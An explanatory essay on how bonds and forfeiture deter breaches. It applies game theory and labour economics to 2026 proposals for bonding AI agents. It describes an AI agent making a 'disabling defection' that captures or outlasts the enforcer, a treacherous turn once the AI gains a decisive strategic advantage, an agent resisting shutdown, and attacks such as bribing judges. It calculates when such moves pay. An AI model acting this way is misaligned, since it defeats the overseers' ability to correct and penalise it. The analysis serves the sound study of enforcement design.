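# When Defection Disables the Enforcer: The Limits of Bonds and Forfeiture

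## What does a bond need in order to deter?

A bond, also called collateral, a deposit or a stake, is something of value that an agent puts up and loses if it breaks an agreement. Courts use bonds to bring defendants to trial, builders use them to win contracts, and in 2026 several research groups proposed them for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks and spend money with little supervision. A bond gives the agent a reason to keep its word, but only if someone can still take the bond after a breach. Forfeiture is the taking of the bond, and the enforcer is whoever or whatever takes it, such as a court, an escrow holder, a vote or a computer program. A bond can therefore fail because the relationship ends before the enforcer acts, or because the breach itself disables the enforcer.

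In construction, a contractor who wins a job buys a performance bond from a surety, a firm that guarantees someone else's obligation. If the contractor abandons the job, the surety pays the owner up to an agreed sum and then seeks repayment from the contractor. The contractor stands to lose the bond, and the surety, backed by the courts, is the enforcer. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for protecting users against the failures of AI agents, lists this arrangement in a table alongside its own mix of escrow, collateral and underwriting for software.

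*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for deals in which one software agent hires another on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in agreement) that also runs programs. The client agent locks its payment in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. The provider agent submits its work, and an evaluator named at the start then releases the payment or sends it back. If a deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes such a contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one, for parties that nobody can sue.

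This escrow holds only the client's money; the provider has posted nothing. In one of the draft's examples, the client also gives the provider capital to convert into another token. Suppose the fee is 1 and the capital is 100. If the provider keeps the capital and never submits, the contract refunds the fee of 1, but the client loses the 100. The provider's side has to lock up its own money for the provider to be at risk. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), an agent's operator (or a surety) deposits collateral in a vault contract before the agent acts. The vault pays a settled claim even if the operator refuses.

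### The deterrence condition

Let G be what the agent gains from a breach, over and above what it would have earned by keeping the agreement. Let B be the value of the bond to the agent, and q the probability that someone detects the breach. The last quantity is the collection probability c: the chance that the enforcer takes the bond, given that the breach has happened and someone has detected it. An agent that keeps the agreement gets its bond back. An agent that breaks it gains G and loses B with probability qc. So the breach costs more than it brings, on average, when

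$$G < q\,c\,B.$$

(This treats the agent as indifferent to risk and lets it keep G even when caught. An enforcer that could also claw back G would deter more, but clawing back takes a working enforcer too.)

Suppose G = 60, B = 100 and q = 0.9. If c = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, which exceeds 60, so the bond deters. If c = 0.5, the expected loss is only 45 and the bond fails, even though the bond and the monitoring are the same. With these numbers, the bond deters only if c is above 2/3.

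The obvious repair is a bigger bond. Rearranged, the condition asks for B > G/(qc), and the required bond grows quickly as collection becomes doubtful:

| Collection probability c | Bond must exceed (G = 60, q = 0.9) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.7 |
| 0.8 | 83.3 |
| 0.5 | 133.3 |
| 0.1 | 666.7 |
| 0.01 | 6,666.7 |
| 0 | no finite bond is enough |

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) provides measured values to compare with q for AI agents. In its system, the company running an agent deposits a reserve in a smart contract, and a user who proves a violation draws a payout from it. Across three benchmarks, the system flagged 63.6 percent of the runs that contained a violation, and 79.8 percent once the researchers changed the agents' software to log more. With the lower figure as q, and G = 60 and B = 100 as before, the bond deters only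 if c is above 0.94, which leaves little room for collection to fail. These are detection rates on test tasks, and an agent trying to hide its violations might well be caught less often.

B is the bond's value to the agent, and an AI agent may not value what it stands to lose. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison term would deter them. An agent built to care about its own funds has a conflict of interest with its user, and one built to care about its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which a penalty on the agent does little to cure (though a bond can still compensate the victim of an honest mistake). Several of the 2026 designs avoid relying on the agent to value money by taking the bond from the person or company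 behind it, which works to the extent that the owner controls what the agent does. The condition applies to whoever decides on the breach, and it assumes that this party values what it posted. The analysis of disabling defection makes this assumption throughout, because a bond can fail even against an agent that would hate to lose it.

### A bond that no one can collect

So far c has been a fixed property of the enforcer, like the solvency of a surety. But c can depend on what the agent does. An agent that overcharges its client leaves the escrow contract and the evaluator as they were. An agent that steals the evaluator's password does not. Since the agent picks its breach, the condition has to hold separately for every breach d within its reach:

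$$G_d < q_d\,c_d\,B \quad \text{for every available } d.$$

If c is zero for one of them, the right-hand side is zero whatever the size of B, and any breach with a positive gain is worth committing. Perfect detection doesn't help either, because no one can take the bond even if everyone sees the breach. A breach of this sort, one that removes, captures or outlasts the enforcer, is called a disabling defection.

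Increasing the amount can therefore fix a bond that is too small, but not one that is uncollectable. When c is zero, the fix has to change the enforcer or the timing instead. In practice the distinction is a little less sharp. At c = 0.01, a bond of about 6,700 would in principle deter an agent who stands to gain 60 by defecting, but few agents could post it.

An uncollectable bond can even do harm. If the agent captures the vault as well as the judge, it can take the deposits inside, including other people's. A stake also ties up capital, which makes honest work less profitable. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that chooses each period between honest work and running off with the money in its care. The payoff for running off always subtracts the whole stake, which amounts to setting both q and c to 1, and only the honest agent bears the cost of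 the tied-up capital. Suppose the agent handles 100, could steal 60 of it, earns a fee of 5 and pays 2 percent per period on its stake, ignoring the cost of doing good work, the cost of re-entering the market and the value of future business. With a stake of 57, theft brings 3 and honest work 3.86, so the stake deters. If collection fails, theft brings 60 and honest work still brings 3.86, a gap of 56.14. Without a stake the gap would be only 55, because the honest agent would save the 1.14 it pays to tie up capital.

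Collection can also fail when the enforcer works as designed. Hua and colleagues describe such an attack on their own insurance scheme. In their running example, the reserve is 1 ether (Ethereum's currency) and each proven violation pays 0.1. A company that knows a reliable way to make its agent misbehave could open ten sessions as its own customer, file ten valid claims and move the whole reserve back to its own wallet before the real victims file. Hua and colleagues note that the empty reserve is public, so the company would damage its reputation and could do this only once. That damage matters little to a company that plans to leave the market anyway.

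### Running out of time and losing control

c can fall to zero over time because bonds expire. The surety's guarantee lapses, the escrow contract returns the deposit, or the deadline for claims passes. If an agent breaches after that date, or so shortly before it that nobody notices in time, the enforcer can still act but has nothing left to take. The prospect of future business acts as an informal bond, and it runs out too. The resulting loss of deterrence in the final round of a relationship is called the last-period problem. If both sides can foresee the end, the problem may spread to earlier rounds through backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first.

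A bond can also stop deterring at any time if power shifts to the agent. The bond is still locked and the claim is still valid, but the agent now controls whoever would enforce it. For example, the agent may have bought a majority of the votes that settle claims. On a blockchain, validators lock up stake and vote on new blocks, and a validator that provably breaks the rules can have its stake confiscated, which is called slashing. An agent that controls enough of the validators can prevent slashing.

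The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no one else can stop or punish its holder. An AI that expected to gain such a lead might make a treacherous turn, cooperating while weak and defecting once it was strong enough to succeed. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the AI starts to expect a better outcome from defecting than from cooperating, and it depends on both the stakes and the chance of success.

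The two causes need different fixes. If the problem is an end date, someone can hold the bond for longer. A longer hold may not help if the agent's power is growing, because the agent could take control of the bond while it is still being held.

### What the 2026 proposals take for granted

Designers of bonds for AI agents have partly addressed the problem of collecting them. Bindschaedler and colleagues built their vault so that an unwilling operator cannot block a payout, but they assume that the smart contracts keep their integrity and leave failures of the blockchain's voting process out of scope. Hua and colleagues assume a ledger that is live and correct, a verifier that follows the protocol, and an agent that cannot modify its harness, the software that connects the AI model to its tools. These assumptions are ordinary for a paper about compensating the owner of a deleted database,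 but they set the probability of a captured enforcer to zero.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) leaves the detailed enforcement mechanism to future work. Audits test how well an agent obeys constraints, resists false information and behaves under pressure, and its weakest result sets its tier. Each tier caps the total penalties the agent may have outstanding, and Baxi proves that this total never exceeds the cap. Baxi lists forfeitable computing time, reputation and escrow as ways to provide enforcement, and remarks that the theorems hold under any enforcement that "faithfully implements" the caps.

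That condition is hard to meet, because the riskiest activity on Baxi's scale of permissions is self-modification and capability expansion, so the agents with the highest clearance may grow into agents that the enforcer cannot handle. A change to an agent's weights voids its certificate until it passes a new audit, but someone has to enforce that rule too. Baxi does recognize that the rule-making could be captured, since coordinated agents could vote to lower the audit thresholds if participants vote on them. Baxi also leaves the choice of institution to future work, and the theorem about the safety of the whole economy holds only where thresholds never fall.

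Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, come closest to the condition above. In their design AI agents with different owners write working rules as smart contracts, software executes them, and a panel of humans judges breaches and takes stake from the owner responsible. They state when this deters a single agent:

$$P_{\text{eff}} \times s_{\min} \times \text{slash rate} > \delta \times V_m.$$

P_eff is the probability of detection, the next two terms give the part of the minimum stake that a breach forfeits, and the right-hand side is the profit an agent can extract from a mission worth V_m. In the earlier notation, this condition is qB > G, with no c. In place of c, Ruan and Zhang make eight trust assumptions, including that the contracts work as written and that enough of the human judges act in good faith. They rely on the underlying platform to protect against attacks on the blockchain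 itself.

Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribing the judges is irrational. Each judge posts a stake, and on the recommended panel of seven, bribing five would cost at least five-sevenths of the mission's value. But taking a judge's stake requires five of the seven votes. Once five judges are corrupt, the two honest ones cannot pass that vote, and the stakes can be collected only if the watchdog that Ruan and Zhang also provide for steps in. If it doesn't, the bribe costs less, because the corrupt judges don't need compensation for stakes they will keep.

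Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that their design offers "no residual defense" if the judges are compromised and most of the working agents are hostile. Their planned main experiment stays well short of those conditions. It starts with 200 agents, 15 percent of them adversarial, and adds 15 more adversarial agents halfway through. Its simulated judge applies fixed rules, so no one can bribe it.

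## Why does cooperation unravel when the last round is known?

Economists usually study the last-period problem with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose Ada and Ben play it ten times. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both see the result of each round before the next one, both know round ten is the last, and each cares only about their own total.

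### Solving the game from the end

In round ten, Ada gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if Ben cooperates. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. No later round depends on her choice, so she defects whatever happened in the first nine rounds, and so does Ben.

In round nine, Ada has a reason to cooperate only if her choice affects what Ben does in round ten. It doesn't, because Ben will defect in round ten anyway. So both defect in round nine. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Ada and Ben earn 10 each, when they could have earned 30 each by cooperating throughout.

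In the deterrence condition, the gain G from a defection is 2, and the informal bond is the future cooperation that a defector would lose. If Ada could expect cooperation in all nine rounds after the first, her bond in round one would be worth 18, because defecting would leave her with 1 instead of 3 in each of those rounds. But nobody cooperates in round ten, so the bond is worth nothing in round nine. Nobody therefore cooperates in round nine either, so the bond is worth nothing in round eight, and the same reasoning applies back to round one.

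This argument requires Ada to be sure that Ben is rational, that Ben is sure she is, and so on for about as many steps as there are rounds. A weaker version requires only that the players learn from experience. Suppose both have got used to cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, which gets them 28 each. If Ada defects one round earlier, she gets 30. Ben's best reply is then to start defecting in round eight, which gets him 28 instead of the 25 he would get by waiting until round ten. Each player gains in turn by defecting one round before the other, until both defect from round one.

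Reinhard Selten's chain store paradox applies backward induction to a threat. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open. The chain earns 5 if the rival stays out, 2 if they share the market, and 0 if it starts a price war. The rival earns 1, 2 and 0 respectively. A price war therefore costs the chain 2, but scaring off even one later rival would gain it 3. In the last town there are no later rivals to scare off, so the chain shares the market. The last rival knows this and opens whatever happened in the 19th town, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival opens and the chain earns 40 in total, when it would have earned 100 if they had all stayed out. The result is called a paradox because few people would expect a real chain to give in to its first rival.

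In this game, the enforcer's willingness to punish unravels. If taking a bond leaves the enforcer worse off, and it takes bonds only to influence later agents, then it has no reason to take one in the last round.

### Ways out of the induction

Backward induction needs a known last round to start from. Suppose instead that after every round the game continues with probability p, and that both players use permanent retaliation: they cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. If Ada always cooperates, she expects 3 per round for 1/(1−p) rounds. If she defects now, she gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

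$$\frac{3}{1-p} \;\ge\; 5+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \;\ge\; \frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5.$$

At p = 0.5 the game lasts two rounds on average. Rational players can therefore cooperate in a game that will probably end within two rounds, but not in one known to last exactly ten. Defecting throughout is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó ran laboratory games with random endings alongside games of known length, and found that people cooperated more when another round was more likely.

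Cooperation can unravel even when a game has no last round. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which the chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls towards 0.5 without reaching it. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 5 while the victim loses 3. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation deters defection only if the chance of another round is at least 0.6. At some date the chance drops below 0.6 for good, and cooperation unravels from that date back to round one. If the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, the requirement is 0.5 and cooperation can survive. Cooperation therefore requires that the players have enough left to lose at every date.

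*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that players can cooperate if the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Doubt about the other player can also sustain cooperation. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) considers a player like Ben who thinks there is a small probability δ that Ada can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying his previous move. This gives a calculating Ada a reputation to protect, because if she defects unprovoked, Ben knows at once that she is calculating, and both defect from then on. Imitating tit-for-tat gives Ben a reason to keep cooperating, which is worth more to her than one defection when many rounds are left.

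For the payoffs used here, the result from Kreps and colleagues implies that Ada plays exactly like a tit-for-tat player as long as more than 6/δ + 2 rounds remain. With δ = 0.1 that is 62 rounds, whether the game has 100 rounds or 10,000. They note that their bounds are loose, so she may well keep cooperating for longer. Both kinds of Ada behave identically during this phase, so Ben's estimate stays at δ however long her good record becomes.

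The last way to prevent unraveling depends on the game played in each round. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the players can't make round ten better or worse depending on what came before. Suppose Ada and Ben can also shut down their venture for a round, and that if either does so, both lose 2. If Ada expects Ben to shut down, she can't gain by choosing differently, and the same is true for Ben, so both shutting down is a second equilibrium. Now they can agree to cooperate for nine rounds and then both defect in the tenth, for 1 each. If someone defects earlier, both shut down in the tenth instead. Defecting in round nine then gains 2 but loses 3 in round ten, so cooperation fails only in the last round.

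Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved the general result that, under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible combination that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. But the punishment hurts both sides. Once Ada has defected, she and Ben would both rather take 1 than lose 2, so they may agree to skip the punishment. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that allowing such agreements can shrink the range of outcomes that players can sustain. A bond that goes to the victim is less likely to be renegotiated away, because the victim gains by collecting it. This also gives the victim a reason to invent a breach.

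### How quickly do people unravel?

When the last round is known, cooperation unravels slowly, and in some groups only partly. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalyzed five earlier experiments and ran a new one with students at New York University. Pairs played a game of four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult, and then changed partners. Each student played 20 or 30 games and always knew how many rounds each would last.

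Embrey and colleagues measure how much trust cooperation requires. They calculate how likely Ada must think it is that Ben is a permanent retaliator, rather than a constant defector, for her expected payoff from retaliation to match that from constant defection. In the ten-round game above, retaliation gets her 30 against a retaliator and 9 against a constant defector, while constant defection gets her 14 and 10. The required probability is therefore 1/17, or about 6 percent. The table gives this probability for each of their four versions of the game, along with how often students cooperated in games 1–15 and 16–30.

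| Payoffs and length | Trust required | Cooperation in first round, early → late games | Cooperation in last round, early → late games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

Almost everyone understood the last round. Extra rounds seem to increase cooperation mainly by making it worth more, not by making the backward induction harder to follow. The two versions that require 41 percent trust differ in length, but first-round cooperation in them was statistically indistinguishable.

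The students did move towards earlier defection. In the easy eight-round game, most learned to cooperate up to a chosen round and defect from then on. Excluding pairs that failed to cooperate at the start, the most common round of first defection moved one round earlier for every ten games played. First-round cooperation rose at the same time because fewer students defected erratically at the beginning.

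These opposing trends explain why earlier experiments seemed to disagree. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues and found that it predicted behavior well. In their ten-round games, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5, which looks like the opposite of unraveling, while cooperation in the last round fell from 14 percent to zero. People also seem to anticipate the end. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players to predict their partners' moves and found that the predictions were generally accurate and differed between games of known and unknown length.

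Thirty games is too few to show where the unraveling stops. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated up to 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, cooperation was still declining slowly, and the first-round rate could stay above 80 percent even after long experience. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) kept people playing for much longer. They recruited 113 people online to play 20 ten-round games a day on 20 weekdays, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1. To discourage dropouts, the researchers held back a $20 bonus until the end, and 94 people finished. First defections moved earlier in the games for about a week, and then the pattern stopped changing. Overall cooperation stayed above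 84 percent throughout.

Cooperation seems to have lasted because 36 of the 94 players almost never defected first, even though this cost them money every day after the first. The others settled on defecting in the last two or three rounds. In simulations without these resilient cooperators, cooperation unraveled to round one. When they made up 40 percent of players, it stayed stable for 4,000 games. The tipping point was about 10 percent.

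Suppose a share α of the population never defects first and everyone else always defects. A player who cooperates until round ten gets 52 against the first group and 28 against the second, while a constant defector gets 34 and 30. The two plans have the same expected payoff at α = 0.1, which is the tipping point.

How far this generalizes is less clear. Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their own simulations and found only a limited effect on the speed of unraveling. Mao's players could also guess that they would meet the same people again, and the payoffs were favorable to cooperation. Language models playing finite games may or may not include any that behave like those 36 people. Even when players cooperated 84 percent of the time, cooperation was still poor in the last rounds. That matters little when every round has the same stakes, but a great deal when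 the largest theft is available at the end.

### A bond held past round ten

Suppose Ada and Ben each post a bond B with an outside enforcer, who holds both bonds until after round ten. The enforcer takes a player's bond if that player defects unprovoked, meaning that the other player has not defected in any earlier round. For now, we assume that the enforcer detects every unprovoked defection and always collects the bond.

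In round ten, with no earlier defection, Ada gets 3 plus her bond, B, if she and Ben both cooperate, and 5 and no bond if she alone defects. She cooperates if B is more than 2. A bond that large also makes cooperation the better choice if Ben defects, since she then gets 0 plus her bond by cooperating and 1 and no bond by defecting.

The induction now supports cooperation. In round nine, both players know that a clean record leads to cooperation in round ten. A player who defects gains 2 but loses the bond and another 2 in the final round. A player who defects in round one loses the bond and 18. Defection is most tempting in the last round, so a bond just above 2 protects all ten rounds, and each player earns 30 and gets the bond back. With imperfect enforcement the requirement is qcB > 2, so if q = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the bond must exceed 2.78. If the enforcer returns the bonds before round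 ten, both players defect in that round, and the original unraveling argument applies again from there. Employers use the same idea when they hold back pay until a worker retires.

The 1996 paper by Benoît and Krishna contains a version without a judge. In their example, both players pay in stakes at the start, which grow to 3 each, the same amount a player gains from one defection. At the end, each player announces how to divide the pot of 6. If the announcements match, they receive those shares, and otherwise they get nothing. Benoît and Krishna show that the pot makes cooperation possible in a long game between patient players, because the players can agree to give a defector a bad share. If the players can react to each other quickly enough, any positive pot is sufficient, since a defector gains little before the other side responds. This helps with small, repeated cheating, but not when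 a single move can take everything.

### When one player chooses the last round

Uncertainty about the end made cooperation possible in the game that continues with probability p. Suppose that in this game Ada acquires a move that lets her defect in any round and, at the same time, cancel both the forfeiture of her bond and Ben's retaliation. For example, she might have taken over the enforcer and made herself indispensable to Ben.

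If canceling retaliation lets Ada keep earning 3 per round afterwards, she earns 5 instead of 3 now and gains 2 in total, whatever the value of p. If it lets her exploit Ben in every later round too, she earns 5 each time and gains 2/(1−p) in total, which grows as the expected future gets longer. The table leaves out the bond, which Ada loses only after an ordinary defection.

| Chance of another round | Keep cooperating | Ordinary defection | Disable, then earn 3 per round | Disable, then earn 5 per round |
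| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 32 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 302 | 500 |

A long future strongly discourages ordinary defection, but it doesn't discourage a defection that disables the enforcer, and it can increase the gain from one. A random ending can sustain cooperation because neither player ever knows that the current round is the last in which they can be punished. Ada does know, because she decides when that round comes. She also has no reason to wait, since the game might end before she makes the disabling move.

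If everyone knows that the move will arrive in, say, round seven, the game again has a known last round. A collectable bond can still keep Ada cooperating before round seven, but only if forfeiture is quick. If forfeiture takes a round to complete, she can defect in round six and cancel it in round seven.

The picture changes if the move can fail. Let it succeed with probability s, and suppose that after a failure Ada loses her bond and Ben retaliates for good. If success lets her go on earning 3 per round, the attempt pays when

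$$2 > (1-s)\left(B+\frac{2p}{1-p}\right).$$

The chance of failure, 1 − s, has the same role as the collection probability c, and the number of rounds left matters again because Ada loses future cooperation if she fails. With p = 0.9 and B = 10, she loses 28 if she fails and gains 2 if she succeeds, so she needs to be about 93 percent sure of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If success lets her exploit Ben from then on, 57 percent is enough. Doubling the bond to 20 raises these thresholds only to about 95 and 64 percent.

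The move may also never become available. Suppose it arrives with probability h before each new round, both players can see when it does, and what happens to Ben afterwards doesn't depend on his earlier behavior. The cooperative part of the game then continues for Ben with probability p(1−h). With p = 0.9 and h = 0.1 this is 0.81, above the 0.5 he needs, so cooperating is still worthwhile for him while he waits. With p = 0.6 and h = 0.2 it is 0.48, and permanent retaliation no longer supports cooperation, even though Ada doesn't have the move yet and may never get it. If Ben can't see the move arrive, he also risks cooperating in the round when Ada uses it, so he needs an even higher chance that cooperation will continue.

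## How do performance bonds and wage contracts deal with the last period?

Most employees know roughly when they will retire, so employment has the same last-period problem as a game with a known number of rounds. The threat of dismissal restrains an official with thirty years of salary ahead, but not one who retires on Friday. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed paying officials who might be tempted by bribes partly through a pension, which they would lose if caught taking them.

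### A pension for an honest official

Suppose an official works for two years and could earn 50 a year elsewhere. Each year someone offers a bribe of 20. If the official accepts, there is a 25 percent chance that the state finds out. If it does, it confiscates the bribe, withholds that year's pay and dismisses the official, who then earns 50 elsewhere that year and in any remaining year. Let w₁ and w₂ be the two wages and P a pension that the state pays after the second year, and suppose for now that there is no interest.

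In year two, an honest official gets w₂ + P. A corrupt one gets 50 with probability 0.25 and 20 + w₂ + P with probability 0.75. Honesty pays at least as well when

$$w_2 + P \;\ge\; 50 + \frac{0.75}{0.25}\times 20 = 110.$$

In year one, the official can expect to earn 110 the following year if he keeps the job, or 50 if he is dismissed. That difference of 60 is enough to deter the first bribe, so w₁ can be 50, the same as the official could earn elsewhere. The state pays 160 in total. Splitting that total into 80 each year would not deter a bribe in year two, because honesty would bring 80 and corruption an expected 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 100 = 87.5.

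For a bribe b and a detection probability q, the official must stand to lose (1−q)b/q, the formula Olken (2017) gives for the one-period case in *Corruption Lecture*. In this example, that is 60. If the official could keep the bribe even after dismissal, the figure would be b/q, or 80. Both figures assume that the collection probability c is 1.

This calculation assumes one decision a year, with the pay arriving afterwards. In a real job, both pay and bribes arrive throughout the year. Suppose the state spreads the 110 evenly over the second year as salary. By the last week, the official has only about 1.15 of the extra 60 left to earn. Accepting a bribe then brings an expected gain of 15 and an expected loss of 0.29. A salary of 50 and a pension of 60 would cost the state the same, but would keep the whole 60 at risk until the official retires.

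The state also needs time to detect bribes. If half of all detections come only after it has paid the pension as a lump sum, the chance of catching the official in time falls to 12.5 percent, and the pension has to rise to 140. A monthly pension that the state can stop reduces this problem.

A job that pays 160 when other jobs pay 100 will attract a queue of applicants, so Becker and Stigler proposed charging an entrance fee. If the official pays 60 on joining and gets 60 back after leaving, lifetime income is the same as elsewhere and the fee is a bond. At 5 percent interest, the official pays in 57.14 and gets 2.86 in interest on top of the first year's wage. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, derive a similar pattern for a whole career when workers are less patient than firms, with a small constant premium every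 year and the full sum at retirement.

### Wages that arrive late

Employers rarely charge new workers a fee. Akerlof and Katz mention that the airline TWA made trainee flight attendants pay up to $1,000 for a course in 1986, which was unusual enough for newspapers to report. But an employer can build up a bond gradually by underpaying workers when they are young and overpaying them when they are old.

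Edward Lazear, in *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979), used such a contract to explain why firms made people retire at a fixed age. Suppose a worker produces 60 a year for 40 years, and the firm pays 50 a year in the first half of the career and 70 in the second. After 20 years the firm has withheld 200, which a dismissed worker would lose. It then returns the money at 10 a year. A worker who earns 70 for producing 60 would like to stay on after year 40, but the firm can't afford that, so both sides agree at the start on a retirement date.

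The contract therefore creates a known last day. The amount at stake falls as that day approaches, from 100 with ten years to go, to 10 with one year to go, to nothing at the end. Rising wages alone don't solve the last-period problem, so the firm has to keep some of the money until the worker has left.

In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), Shapiro and Stiglitz considered constant wages higher than a dismissed worker could expect elsewhere, which economists call efficiency wages. If many firms pay them, fewer people find work, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal more costly for workers. The workers in this model live forever, so they never reach a last period.

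For workers who do retire, the results are worse. Suppose a worker earns 55 a year, could earn 50 elsewhere, and values shirking at 10 a year. The firm catches a shirker at a rate of 10 percent a year, so the worker has to have 10/0.1 = 100 to lose. Someone who plans to shirk until retirement, τ years away, collects 15 a year more than elsewhere (the premium plus the benefit of shirking) until the firm notices. Without interest, the job is therefore worth

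$$150\,(1-e^{-0.1\tau})$$

more than the alternative. This is below 100 for the last 11 years, and the worker shirks throughout them. Raising the wage to 70 shortens the period to about 4 years. No constant wage removes it completely, because the future premium always falls to zero by the last day.

Deferred pay has the opposite weakness, in that it does not deter shirking early in a career. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, describe the money a firm holds back as a trust fund that the worker loses on dismissal. The fund starts empty. If the firm holds back 10 a year from a market wage of 50, the fund takes ten years to reach the 100 needed to deter shirking. Even a firm that paid nothing until retirement would face two years of shirking.

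Akerlof and Katz show that in their basic model, paying above the market rate is cheaper for the firm. With these numbers and a 40-year career, a firm that defers all pay but adds no premium spends 2,000 on 38 years of work, or 52.63 a year. A firm that promises an extra 100 at retirement spends 2,100 on 40 years of work, or 52.50 a year. Deferring pay without a premium can be cheaper if new workers produce little in any case. Akerlof and Katz also suggest giving recruits jobs that are easy to monitor and moving them to positions of trust once they have enough to lose.

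### Firms that lose their customers

A firm can post a similar bond with its customers. Klein and Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), considered goods whose quality buyers can't judge in advance. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 tools a year, and a good tool costs 8 to make and a poor one 5. By secretly switching to poor tools, the firm gains 3,000 in a year but then loses its customers. At 5 percent interest, losing them costs the firm at least 3,000 only if it would otherwise earn at least 150 a year, so the price must be at least 8.15 to deter the switch.

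Profits like these attract competitors. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms compete them away by spending on things that would be worthless without customers, such as a brand name or a distinctive shop, and that spending serves as the bond. A firm that plans to close in a year would gain 3,000 by selling poor tools and lose about 150 in future profit. It has more to lose if its owner hopes to sell the brand name and the buyer would hear about the poor tools before the sale.

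The arrangements differ most in how much they leave at stake at the end:

| Arrangement | What a breach forfeits | Who takes it, and when | Left to lose on the last day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pension with entrance fee (Becker and Stigler) | The pension | The state, until it has paid | The whole pension |
| Rising wages (Lazear) | Earlier earnings not yet paid | The employer, on dismissal | Only a final payment, if there is one |
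| Efficiency wages (Shapiro and Stiglitz) | Future pay above the market rate | The employer, on dismissal | Nothing |
| Trust fund with premium (Akerlof and Katz) | Deferred pay and the premium | The employer, on dismissal | The whole fund |
| Brand name (Klein and Leffler) | Future profits | Customers, once they notice | The resale value of the name |

### How people behave near the end

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so a second-term mayor cannot run in the next election. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan 2011) uses reports from a government audit program to compare first- and second-term mayors in municipalities audited before the 2004 elections. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources.

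Simply comparing first-term and second-term mayors doesn't isolate the effect of having no next election to face. Second-term mayors have won twice, so the comparison understates the effect if voters remove the worst thieves after one term, and overstates it if stolen money helps win elections. Second-term mayors have also had four more years to learn which contracts are easy to inflate. But the gap was larger where elections were competitive, which experience alone wouldn't explain. In less competitive races, a first-term mayor with a safe lead can steal more and still expect to win, which would narrow the gap.

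Ferraz and Finan also found little difference in corruption between first- and second-term mayors in places with local media or a public prosecutor. Where there were no local media, the prospect of re-election reduced corruption by 9 percentage points. We would expect this pattern if the threat of prosecution, which continues after a mayor's last term, partly replaced the threat of losing the next election. But places with prosecutors may differ in other ways too, so the evidence is only suggestive.

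The evidence on police officers is weaker. Stinson, Liederbach and Freiburger, in *Late-Stage Police Crime*, searched news reports for arrests of American officers from 2005 to 2007 and found 2,119 criminal cases. In the 1,434 cases with a known length of service, crime peaked in the fourth year and then declined, with spikes in years 9, 10, 14 and 18. Officers with at least 18 years of service accounted for 250 cases, or 17.4 percent. Compared with the other arrested officers, they were more often supervisors and their crimes were more often for profit.

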